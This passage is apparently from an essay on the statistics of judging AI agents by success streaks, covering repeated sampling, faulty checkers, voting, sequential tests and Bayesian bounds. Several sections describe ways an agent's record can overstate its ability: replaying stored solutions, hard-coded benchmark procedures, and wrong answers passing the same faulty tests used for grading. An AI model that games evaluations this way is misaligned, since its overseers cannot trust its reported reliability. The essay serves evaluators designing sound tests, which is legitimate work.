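Suppose each sample, meaning one candidate solution, is correct with probability q = 0.05. If the agent submits the first sample it produces, its success probability per attempt, p, is also 0.05. By the waiting-time formula from the previous section, five successes in a row take an average of

(0.05^−5 − 1) / 0.95 ≈ 3.4 million

attempts, with one sample in each.

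Now suppose the agent can run a perfect checker on its own samples, one that accepts every correct sample and rejects every wrong one. The agent samples until the checker accepts one or it has used m samples. The attempt fails only if all m samples are wrong, so p = 1 − 0.95^m. The attempt uses p/q samples on average, because it stops at the first correct one.

| Samples allowed per attempt | Success probability per attempt | Chance that the first five attempts succeed | Average samples to reach five in a row |
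|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.00003% | 3.4 million |
| 5 | 23% | 0.06% | 9,900 |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 1,300 |
| 30 | 79% | 30% | 170 |
| 90 | 99% | 95% | 100 |

A sample has the same chance of being correct in every row, but the effect of a wrong sample differs. When each sample is a scored attempt, a wrong one resets the streak, so the agent needs five consecutive correct samples. When wrong samples stay inside an attempt, they don't reset the streak, so the agent needs only five correct samples in total, which takes 5/0.05 = 100 samples on average.

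The number of samples an attempt must allow follows from the chance of failure. One attempt fails with probability (1 − q)^m, so the chance that at least one of k attempts fails is at most k(1 − q)^m. To keep this below a chosen limit δ, the agent needs

k(1 − q)^m ≤ δ

m ≥ ln(k/δ) / [−ln(1 − q)] ≈ ln(k/δ) / q

For k = 5 and δ = 5%, the approximation gives 92 samples per attempt and the exact expression gives 90. A streak of 100 needs 149 samples per attempt, only about two thirds more than a streak of 5. With one sample per attempt, each further success in the streak multiplies the number of samples needed by about 20.

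The runtime budget determines which case applies. If one sample and its check take a minute, an agent allowed one minute per attempt needs an average of 6.4 years to get five successes in a row. An agent allowed up to ten minutes per attempt needs about 21 hours, and one allowed up to ninety minutes needs less than two hours. A longer limit per attempt shortens the whole test because the agent can discard its mistakes before anyone scores them.

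A limit in minutes restricts only an agent that works on one sample at a time. An agent that runs 90 copies of itself in parallel could finish all 90 samples within a minute. A limit on tokens or money covers all the copies together.

These figures assume independent samples. If the agent misreads the task at the start of 5% of attempts and this spoils every later sample in those attempts, p cannot exceed 95% and the chance of five successes in a row cannot exceed about 77%. Extra computing within an attempt can also be wasted if the agent uses it for something other than new samples and checks. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, and found that a higher reasoning-effort setting lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

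### Repeated sampling in practice

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. Coverage kept growing on several kinds of task as the number of samples increased over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250. The best single-sample system at the time solved 43%.

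Coverage grows much more slowly than the coin model predicts from the average success rate. If every fault in SWE-bench Lite had a 15.9% chance of being solved per sample, 25 samples would have solved almost 99% of them. Recent models show the same gap. In *Hippo* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64.3% of tasks on four simulated websites in an average attempt and 73.6% at least once in eight attempts. If every task had a 64.3% chance of success per attempt, eight independent attempts would have completed more than 99.9% of them at least once. Much of the failure came from tasks on which the agent had a very low chance of success, where more sampling helps little. The 5% in the example must therefore be the agent's success rate on the particular task being tested, because an agent could average 5% over many tasks and still have a rate of zero on this one.

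When many tasks share a budget, the number solved also depends on which tasks get the extra samples. If each sample solves a task with probability q, going from m samples to m + 1 adds q(1 − q)^m to the chance of solving it. This gain is small for tasks that are nearly hopeless or nearly certain. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) used this result to test ways of dividing attempts among tasks when a checker confirms each success. On the hardest set of problems, a policy given a related model's success rate on each problem raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. The improvement almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers.

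### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Suppose the checker accepts every correct sample but also 1% of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first sample that it accepts. Let a be the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the success probability after up to m samples as

p = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^m]

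The bracketed term is the chance that the checker accepts something, and a/s is the share of accepted samples that are correct. More sampling moves the bracketed term towards 1 but does not change a/s. In the example, a = 0.05 and s = 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0595, so p cannot exceed 84%, however much the agent samples. So the chance that the first five attempts all succeed cannot exceed 0.84^5, or 42%.

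| Wrong samples accepted | Highest success probability per attempt | Highest chance of five in a row | Highest chance of twenty in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 91% | 69% |
| 1% | 84% | 42% | 3% |
| 5% | 51% | 4% | 0.0002% |

For a 95% chance of five in a row, the checker can accept at most about one in 1,800 wrong samples. It must be this strict because the agent produces nineteen wrong samples for every correct one. If half of the agent's samples were correct, the checker that accepts 1% of wrong ones would be enough for the same 95% chance.

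The 42% limit applies to the first five attempts. If the streak may occur at any point and attempts are unlimited, the agent reaches it after about 146 samples on average, compared with 100 with a perfect checker. A faulty checker therefore seriously hinders brute force only when the rule also limits failures or attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated the ceiling on repeated sampling with short programming problems. They generated at least 200 samples per problem for models of different strengths, used the tests from the HumanEval benchmark as the checker, and graded the accepted samples with many more tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For several of these models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked sample from GPT-4o, so unlimited sampling could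 not have closed the gap.

They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that the checker accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four models, even though drawing samples carried no penalty. The agents solved easy problems within a few samples, so a problem that was still unsolved after many was probably hard, and the next sample to pass was more likely to be wrong. A long wait for a passing sample suggests that q is low when the difficulty of the task is unknown, but it doesn't change the share a/s on a single task with a known q. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, with human experts checking the accepted answers.

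Stroebl and colleagues tested only 2024 models on coding tasks with human-written tests, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic. Its height depends on how often the checker accepts wrong answers. Iyengar found that HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding about weaker models, which concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that are accepted. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them. If a model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its mistakes, 97% of its accepted programs are correct. If a model is right 5% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its mistakes, only 78% of its accepted programs are correct.

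Language models can be much worse than tests at checking answers. In Iyengar's analysis of mathematics answers, eight model judges accepted, on average, 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, the agent in the example could raise its success probability from 5% to only about 9%. Asking more judges helped little, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight.

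False rejections do less harm when the agent can keep sampling. If a checker rejects half of all correct samples but never accepts a wrong one, the agent needs about twice as many samples, but its success rate still approaches 100%. When there is no time for another sample, false rejections lower the success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering single attempts with a model that judged patches lowered it from 32.5% to 25.1%.

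These ceilings apply to true success. If the evaluator grades with the same faulty tests that the agent uses as its checker, every wrong sample that passes counts as a success, and the agent can have an unbroken streak on record. Stroebl and colleagues detected the false acceptances only because they graded with different tests.

### Replaying a stored solution

An agent can also reach a streak in far fewer attempts by remembering a solution that worked. Suppose the evaluator repeats exactly the same task, each attempt allows one sample, and the agent learns whether it succeeded. It needs 20 attempts on average to find a correct solution. If it stores that solution and submits it four more times, it reaches five successes in a row after an average of 24 attempts instead of 3.4 million. Its chance of doing so within 100 attempts is 99%, compared with 0.003% for an agent without memory.

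A cap on failures makes replay harder because the agent must find the solution before it reaches the cap. If the evaluator rejects the agent at its third failure, replay works only when one of the first three samples is correct, and the chance of that is 14%. Without memory, the agent's chance of passing is about one in a million.

When an agent replays its first success, its attempts are no longer independent, and the later ones show only that it can repeat what it did. Developers can produce the same effect by writing solutions into the agent beforehand. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Agents That Matter* that a lookup table could score 100% on many agent benchmarks. They examined STeP, then the leading agent on the website benchmark WebArena, and found that it relied on procedures written for the benchmark's own tasks. For example, it opened a user's profile by adding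 a fixed ending to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Its score of 35.8% was a poor guide to how it would perform on other websites. Only eight of the 33 agent benchmarks they reviewed had, or planned, suitable unseen material for testing.

*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) measured replay by giving robots a memory of earlier work and comparing their arm movements with the stored coordinates. When the layout of the objects never changed, a median of 76% of the movements in successful attempts ended within a centimetre of a stored position, compared with 3% for robots without the memory. On layouts absent from the memory, the robots with memory reused only 11%, so those successes depended much less on copying.

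Other kinds of memory help less. *VRL-Bench* (2026) tested an agent that writes notes about each failure and reads them before trying again. After five attempts at questions that require combining several facts, the agent had solved 49% with its notes and 50% without them. In a simulated household, it solved 15 tasks only with the notes and 13 only without them. An agent that reads notes on a failure may return to the same wrong idea, whereas it can reuse a stored success for as long as the task stays the same.

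Users often want an agent to reuse old solutions. *DeltaReplay* (2026), a system for operating phones, adapts records of earlier tasks and improved most when its memory held the same task or one built from the same template. Two other ways of using the same records had success rates of 41.4% and 47.4%, below the 49.1% achieved with no memory. Recognizing which parts of a record still apply is a useful skill, and only a test with changed details can measure it.

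### Voting without a checker

Many tasks have no checker, but an agent can still compare its samples. If it produces the correct answer more often than any other single answer, choosing the most frequent answer among the samples will usually find it, even when most samples are wrong.

Suppose 5% of samples give the right answer, 1% repeat the same mistake, and the other 94% are each wrong in a different way. An agent that samples until one answer leads every other by three votes will choose correctly more than 99% of the time, so it has better than a 95% chance of getting five right in a row. Voting takes around 90 samples per attempt, compared with 20 if the agent could check each answer perfectly.

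Now suppose the repeated mistake appears in 6% of samples instead of 1%. In a contest between the two answers, the right one gains a lead of three first with probability

1 / [1 + (0.06/0.05)^3] = 37%

and a lead of ten first with probability 14%. More voting now makes the agent more consistently wrong. This problem is common on real questions. Iyengar reports that majority voting with the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43% on a set of mathematics problems, although with enough samples the model produced a right answer to 98% of them.

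Voting works better on small steps, where the right answer is usually the most common one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi with a system called MAKER. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each vote on a move, MAKER made a separate call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER accepted an answer once it led every other by three votes. It discarded badly formatted responses and any that reached 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. MAKER completed the puzzle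 without an error.

To see why such a small lead is enough, let x be the chance that a vote is right, and assume that all wrong votes go to the same alternative. The chance of completing s steps with a required lead of r votes is

[1 + ((1 − x)/x)^r]^(−s)

The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand for short responses. At exactly that rate, an agent without voting has practically no chance of making a million moves correctly. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

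The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so total compute grows in proportion to s ln s. A puzzle with 30 disks needs about a thousand times as many moves as one with 20, but raising the lead from three to four would again give a 99.9% chance of finishing. Sampling with a checker has the same logarithmic growth because in both cases the agent corrects its errors before they can end the streak.

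The amount of sampling needed rises much faster if each call has to produce several steps, because two samples rarely agree on a long sequence. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, a useful vote takes about 2.6 times as much sampling per step with ten steps per call as with one, and about 34,000 times as much with a hundred.

The experiment is strong evidence that voting can make execution reliable, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, the puzzle divides naturally into small moves with one right answer each, and ordinary software can solve it. The method needs the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one at every step, and errors were not fully independent even here. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict, until MAKER discarded the suspicious responses.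 One move needed 18 rounds of voting. In a less regular task, a single step on which the model consistently makes the same mistake would end the streak.

### How a streak changes the best time limit

In the restart example from the section on runtime budgets, an agent succeeds after 10 minutes in 30% of attempts, after 100 minutes in another 20%, and never in the rest. A 10-minute cutoff produces a single success much faster than a 100-minute cutoff. But when a streak is required, each stopped attempt resets the count, so the higher success rate of the 100-minute cutoff matters more.

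The average total time is the average number of attempts multiplied by the average length of an attempt, which is 10 minutes with the short cutoff and 73 minutes with the long one.

| Successes in a row | 10-minute cutoff | 100-minute cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 minutes | 146 minutes |
| 2 | 144 minutes | 438 minutes |
| 3 | 515 minutes | 1,022 minutes |
| 4 | 1,749 minutes | 2,190 minutes |
| 5 | 5,865 minutes | 4,526 minutes |
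| 6 | 19,582 minutes | 9,198 minutes |

The short cutoff is faster for streaks of up to four successes, and the long one is faster for streaks of five or more. The long cutoff eventually becomes faster because each extra success multiplies its time by a little over 2, compared with a little over 3.3 for the short cutoff.

If the rules allow the user to change the cutoff between attempts, the quickest plan for a streak of five uses the 10-minute cutoff until the agent has two successes in a row and the 100-minute cutoff after that. This takes about 2,180 minutes on average, less than half as long as either fixed cutoff. Switching helps because an agent with no progress loses little by failing, while an agent one success away from finishing loses four successes.

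Letting the agent restart within an attempt saves far more time. Suppose each 100-minute attempt allows up to ten separate 10-minute tries, and the agent stops when a perfect checker accepts one. Each attempt then succeeds 97% of the time, and five successes in a row take about 177 minutes, compared with 5,865 minutes when each 10-minute try is scored separately.

### Whether sampling inside an attempt counts as ability

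The argument for counting brute-force sampling as reliable success is that users care about the result. If an agent reliably delivers a correct proof within an hour, the number of failed drafts it discarded makes no difference to them. People also try ideas, test them and throw most of them away. Forbidding this in an agent would be hard anyway, because one long chain of reasoning can contain many abandoned solutions.

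Repeated sampling also matters in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a single success may be enough. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, tested models on high-school-level hacking exercises. GPT-4 solved 47% of them with one attempt and 62% with up to ten, starting from a clean state each time. Their best agent solved 95% with up to five attempts, but it also had better instructions and tools. They concluded that earlier studies had understated what models could do.

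Kapoor and colleagues take the opposing view, that sampling can hide how weak the underlying agent is. They argue that accuracy alone cannot show progress because developers can raise it by "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying". On HumanEval, they compared complicated coding agents with simple strategies that kept asking a model for another program until one passed the example tests. One of these strategies, which gradually raised the temperature, was about as accurate as the best agent. Two of the complicated agents cost over 50% more than this strategy, and a third cost over 50 times more. The agents' planning and debugging may have added nothing beyond what plain retries achieve.

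Repeated sampling can also stop working when a task becomes slightly harder. With 90 samples per attempt and q = 0.05, the agent has a 95% chance of five successes in a row. If q falls to 0.005, the same budget gives it a 0.6% chance, and restoring the original reliability takes about ten times as many samples. There may also be no reliable checker. For example, a programmer fixing a new fault rarely has a complete set of tests for the answer. Some actions can't be used as samples, since a booking agent can't make 90 real reservations to find out which one is correct.

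A success found by repeated sampling should count if the people relying on the agent will have the same checker and budget as in the test, and if failed samples do no harm. The streak then measures the reliability of the whole system, including the checker. It does not show how reliable a single answer from the model is, so a report of five successes in a row should also give the number of samples per attempt and, where possible, the success rate of a single sample.

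An evaluator who wants to exclude brute force needs more than a streak requirement, because different rules block different shortcuts:

- **Fresh instances.** Changing the details of the task in every attempt makes a stored answer useless. The new versions should be equally hard, and the developers must not have seen them. This does nothing to stop sampling inside an attempt.
- **No access to the grader.** Hiding the grader's tests denies the agent a perfect checker, and withholding verdicts until the series ends stops it from learning which solution to replay. The agent can still write its own tests or take a vote.
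- **A budget for each attempt.** A limit on tokens or money, covering all parallel copies, restricts every form of sampling inside an attempt. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a cap on cost or steps for each run as its main limit. If another limit, such as twelve hours on one benchmark, stopped a run early, the best candidate so far received the score.

An evaluator can choose a budget that requires a minimum quality from each sample. If an attempt has room for ten samples and the agent has a perfect checker, q must be at least about 37% for a 95% chance of succeeding five times in a row. With room for only one sample, q must be at least about 99%. Too tight a budget would also exclude agents that solve the task by working carefully for a long time, so the evaluator has to leave enough time for one thorough solution but not for ninety guesses.

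## What a record of runs proves

Even after blocking every shortcut, an evaluator has to estimate the agent's success probability p from a list of successes and failures. An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs might have p = 0.99, or it might have a much lower p and have been lucky. The evaluator can't tell for certain which is true, but can rule out values of p that would make five straight successes very unlikely.

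### Records without a failure

Suppose the evaluator plans k attempts and all of them succeed. An agent with success probability p does this with probability p^k. The 95% lower bound is the p for which that probability is exactly 5%:

p^k = 0.05

p = 0.05^(1/k)

If p were any lower, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. A 99% bound uses 0.01 in place of 0.05.

| Successes, with no failures | 95% lower bound on p | 99% lower bound on p |
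|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | 74% | 63% |
| 20 | 86% | 79% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

Five successes out of five are compatible with an agent that fails 45% of the time. For longer records without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/k, where k is the number of runs, so halving it takes twice as many runs.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. An evaluator who calculates such bounds for many agents will set the bound above the true p at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this agent's p exceeds 55%, which depends on how common weak agents were before the test.

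### Ten runs of a network attack

Most records contain some failures. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model, tested later, finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI gives no confidence intervals for these counts.

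The standard exact interval, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, applies the reasoning above in both directions. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end is the p at which an agent would have only a 2.5% chance of 3 or more successes. The upper end is the p at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of 3 or fewer. For c successes in n runs, the two ends solve

P(at least c successes in n runs) = 0.025

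P(at most c successes in n runs) = 0.025

The exact 95% interval is 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. "Exact" means that the interval includes the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. This guarantee usually makes the interval wider than necessary. In *AgentAssay*, a report on testing whether a change has made an agent worse, Bhardwaj (2026) prefers the approximate Wilson interval for small samples and keeps the exact one for formal guarantees. The Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the newer one.

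Ten runs of each version are too few to tell whether one is better. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would happen 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need 40 to 50 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

AISI has other evidence that the newer Mythos version is stronger. That version completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the older Mythos version, but this is poor evidence that the two models are equally good, since either model's true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

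The small sample matters less if the question is whether the model can carry out the attack at all, because one valid success proves that p is above zero. Three successes in ten runs put the one-sided 95% lower bound on p at about 9%, which is high enough to worry about if an attacker can keep trying. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so these rates may not hold on a defended network.

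### Planned streaks and found streaks

The bound of 0.05^(1/k) applies only if the evaluator chose the k attempts beforehand. The booking agent, with p = 0.7, has a 2.8% chance of succeeding in all of its first ten attempts, but a 58% chance of ten successes in a row somewhere in 100 attempts. A streak of ten found by searching a record of 100 runs therefore rules out only values of p below about 51%, compared with 74% for ten attempts chosen beforehand. If nobody knows how long the record was, the streak gives no useful bound, because any agent that can succeed at all will eventually produce one.

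An evaluator who has the full record should estimate the success probability p from the number of successes rather than the longest streak. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 of 100 runs and its longest streak is ten. The streak alone is compatible with a p from 47% to 85%, while the count narrows the range to 60–79%. If p is constant, the streak adds no information about p beyond the count, because every order of 70 successes and 30 failures has the same probability, p^70 × (1 − p)^30.

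Developers can create the same problem by searching among versions of an agent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes three changes to a small coding agent that each beat the original in a first screening, by between 1.0 and 6.2 percentage points. Each change then had a single test on new tasks, with a pass rule fixed in advance. Two of them did worse than the original, by 0.35 and 0.39 points. The third gained 4.10 points but also failed, because the probability of such a gain by chance was 4.05% and the rule's limit was 2.5%. The unchanged agent's score moved by 1.17 points when it repeated 128 of the tasks. The third change may be a real improvement, but the evidence for it has to come from the planned test, because the developers chose it for doing well in the screening.

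### When a streak is the right evidence

Some tutoring programs move students to the next topic once they answer several questions in a row correctly. This rule ignores everything before the last mistake, which makes sense if the student is learning, because the student made the old mistakes before acquiring the skill.

Bayesian knowledge tracing, a common model of learning, makes this precise. The student starts without the skill and has a fixed chance of learning it after each question. Until then, the student can answer correctly only by guessing. Once learned, the skill is never forgotten. Suppose also that a student who has the skill never makes a careless mistake. A wrong answer then proves that the student had not yet learned the skill, so any earlier correct answers were guesses. If guesses are right half the time and the chance of learning is 10% per question, the probability that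 the student has the skill passes 95% after six correct answers in a row. The best rule in this model is therefore to require a streak of correct answers and restart the count from zero after a mistake.

If students who have a skill still get 10% of questions wrong, a wrong answer only cuts the odds that a student has the skill to a fifth. After a long run of correct answers, those odds are high enough that one mistake changes little, so resetting the streak to zero wastes evidence.

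Kelly, Wang and colleagues tested streak rules in *Defining Mastery*, using data from the tutoring program ASSISTments. Of 285 students who got their first three questions right, 228 (80%) also got the next two right. Three successes alone rule out only a p below 37%, so the three-in-a-row rule probably worked this well because many students already knew the material. It did worse on a "transfer" question, which tests the skill in a different form. Of the students with three in a row, 17 of 33 answered it correctly, compared with 16 of 23 with five in a row. These groups are too small to show that the longer streak made the difference.

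An agent that stores a correct solution and replays it fits the learning model well. In the previous section's example, its success probability jumps from 5% to nearly 100% when it finds the solution. If it fails 19 times and then succeeds five times, the full count gives an estimate of 21% for p, but the final streak predicts its next attempt at the same task much better.

The model fits other agents with memory less well. An agent may write notes about its failures without getting better, as in the *VRL-Bench* experiment. Slips are also common, because random sampling can make an agent fail at a task it usually does correctly. An agent can also lose what it learned, for example if a website changes and a stored procedure stops working. Even when the model fits, a streak on a repeated task, like three correct answers to similar questions, may not carry over to a new version.

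A cleaner approach is to let the agent learn first and test it only after its memory is fixed. Vatsa and Eiers (2026) did something similar with simulated telephone support in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*. They used records of past conversations to calculate the best next step in each situation, then froze these decisions before testing. On problems with faults absent from the training data, the model Qwen3.8-27B solved nearly every task on all three attempts with these decisions and fewer than half without them. Because the system did not learn during the test, p stayed fixed and the full count was the right measure, but the result is only indirect evidence about agents with memory.

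### Wald's sequential test

A streak rule treats every failure as fatal to the count. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that gives each failure a cost based on how much evidence it provides. The evaluator chooses an unacceptable success probability and a good one, here 0.5 and 0.9, and after each attempt updates the ratio

(probability of the record if p = 0.9) / (probability of the record if p = 0.5)

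The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each failure by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the evaluator accepts the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

Five straight successes bring the ratio to 18.9, just short of the limit, so the agent needs six. A failure divides the ratio by five, which cancels

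ln 5 / ln 1.8 ≈ 2.7

successes. If the agent fails after five successes, it needs three more to pass. Under a rule of six in a row, it would need six more. An agent that fails its first two attempts is out.

How much a failure counts against an agent depends on the two success probabilities being compared. With 0.8 as the unacceptable value and 0.95 as the good one, the agent needs 18 straight successes to pass, and each failure cancels about eight successes. If a good agent never fails, a single failure reduces the likelihood ratio to zero. Testing p = 0.5 against p = 1, for example, requires the first five attempts to succeed. A strict streak rule is therefore the right test when a good agent never fails.

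To reach the same error rates with a fixed number of runs, the evaluator would need 13 attempts and require at least 10 successes. Wald's test takes 6.5 attempts on average if p = 0.5 and 8.6 if p = 0.9. The saving was larger in Bhardwaj's experiments with five models, where Wald's test reduced the number of runs by 78%. Bhardwaj estimates that a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 per scenario to detect a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run, that would cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time the developers change the agent. The saving will vary between agents because Wald's test stops soonest when an agent's success rate is well above or well below both of the values it compares.

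An evaluator who expects the agent to improve at some unknown moment can use the same scores but reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls lower. Early failures then can't count against the agent for long, and a later failure removes only part of its progress. Factories use this method, called a CUSUM chart, to detect when a process has changed. Like a streak rule without a cap, it will eventually pass an agent that never improves.

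### Four rules compared

The table compares Wald's test with three simpler rules. Each cell gives the agent's chance of passing, then the average number of attempts. Every test ends as soon as the result is certain.

| Rule | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the first five | 3.1%, 1.9 attempts | 33%, 3.4 attempts | 77%, 4.5 attempts |
| Five in a row at any time | 100%, 62 attempts | 100%, 10.3 attempts | 100%, 5.8 attempts |
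| 18 of 20 | 0.02%, 6.0 attempts | 21%, 13.5 attempts | 92%, 18.5 attempts |
| Wald's test, 0.5 against 0.9 | 3.4%, 6.5 attempts | 77%, 11.8 attempts | 99.5%, 7.1 attempts |

Requiring success on all of the first five attempts excludes the coin-flip agent about as well as Wald's test does. But the first-five rule also rejects the best agent 23% of the time, while Wald's test almost never does and takes fewer than three extra attempts on average. Requiring five successes in a row at any point is useless as a pass mark, although how long an agent takes to reach that streak is informative.

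Wald's test passes the agent with p = 0.8 in 77% of cases because its results look more like those of an agent with p = 0.9 than one with p = 0.5. This agent also takes longest to judge. An evaluator who considers 80% too low should choose the 18-of-20 rule, which rejects this agent about four times out of five, or set Wald's unacceptable value at 0.8. Both options take longer to approve the best agent. When the unacceptable and good success rates are close together, no rule can quickly and reliably reject bad agents and pass good ones.

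### How many more runs to demand after a failure

Suppose an agent must succeed 59 times in a row to support a claim of 95% reliability, and it fails on attempt 10. The developers fix the cause and ask for another test. Requiring a new streak of 59 seems strict, since it gives the agent no credit for its first nine successes.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered this question for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software would fail in fewer than one in a thousand emergencies. They calculated that this would take 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. They argued that an early failure is evidence against the software as a whole, so repeating the same test afterwards is too lenient.

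| First failure occurs at test | Further tests required without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

The two stages always add up to 6,635 tests, the number needed to support the claim with one failure. For the agent, the total is 93, so it needs another 83 successes instead of 59 after a failure on attempt 10, but only 34 more after a failure on attempt 59.

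Littlewood and Wright disliked the last result because failing one series of tests should not make the next series easier. They preferred a requirement about future performance, such as a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 emergencies. This also takes 4,602 tests at first, but after a failure the next series is always longer than the original. Even if the failure comes on the last test, the software must pass another 4,627 in a row.

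Littlewood and Wright don't assume that the repair lowered the total failure rate, since nobody knows how much the fault contributed to it. But they also make no allowance for a repair that introduces a worse fault, which they admit is not cautious enough. This may be a bigger problem for LLM agents, where a change in the instructions can affect every task.

Extending a test after each failure also weakens ordinary confidence bounds. An agent with p = 0.95 has a 4.8% chance of succeeding in all of its first 59 attempts. If the evaluator extends the test to 93 attempts after one failure, to 124 after two and to 153 after three, the agent's chance of passing at some point rises to 10.6%. Each bound is correct by itself, but the agent gets four chances to meet one. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes this as a general problem with methods that assume a fixed sample, and recommends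 "e-processes", which stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

Wald's ratio is an e-process. If p = 0.5, one attempt multiplies the ratio on average by

0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1

so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An evaluator can therefore check the ratio after every run, continue for as long as the budget lasts, and accept the agent if the ratio ever reaches 20. An agent with p of 0.5 or less will pass at most 5% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models with fewer human judgements. Its guarantee requires the model to stay the same throughout, so a repaired agent needs a new test.

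### Starting from a prior

Bayesian methods answer the question users usually ask, which is how likely the agent is to succeed next time. The evaluator starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each value of p was before the test, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k successes out of k, it gives the chance that the next m attempts all succeed as

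(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

An agent that has succeeded on 20 runs in a row has a 21/41 chance, or about 51%, of succeeding on all of the next 20.

With uniform priors for both versions of Mythos Preview, there is a 90% probability that the one with 6 successes in 10 is better than the one with 3. This is consistent with the earlier result that chance alone would produce such a split 37% of the time, because the Bayesian calculation assigns zero probability to the versions being exactly equal and only estimates which one is better.

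The prior matters most when there are no failures to outweigh it. With the usual family of priors, the evaluator can express an opinion about p as the number of successes and failures in an imaginary earlier test, and these need not be whole numbers. Rahrouh (2005), in *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, found that the number of runs needed depends heavily on the choice of prior, even among priors meant to represent ignorance.

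| Imaginary earlier results | After 20 successes, chance of 20 more | Successes needed for a 95% chance of ten more |
|---|---|---|
| One success, one failure (uniform) | 51% | 189 |
| Half a success, half a failure | 71% | 93 |
| No successes, one failure | 50% | 190 |

Rahrouh recommends the last prior for demonstrating reliability, because the real successes then have to outweigh a failure. The middle prior halves the testing required, but only by assuming that an agent that almost never fails is much more likely. An evaluator using a Bayesian method should therefore state the prior and, if the record has no failures, report the result under another prior as well.

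### Very low success rates

For dangerous capabilities, the difficulty is showing that the success rate is close to zero. If an agent fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on its p is still 26%. Ruling out a success rate of 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 failures in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 299 attempts could use about 30 billion tokens.

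*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined two shortcuts that Phuong and colleagues had proposed. The first divides a task into milestones, measures the success rate for each, and multiplies the rates. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent completes each 10% of the time, so that p is 1%. An evaluator who does 100 complete runs has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 runs of each stage, the evaluator can expect about ten successes in each, and the typical error of the estimate falls from 1.0 percentage points to 0.4.

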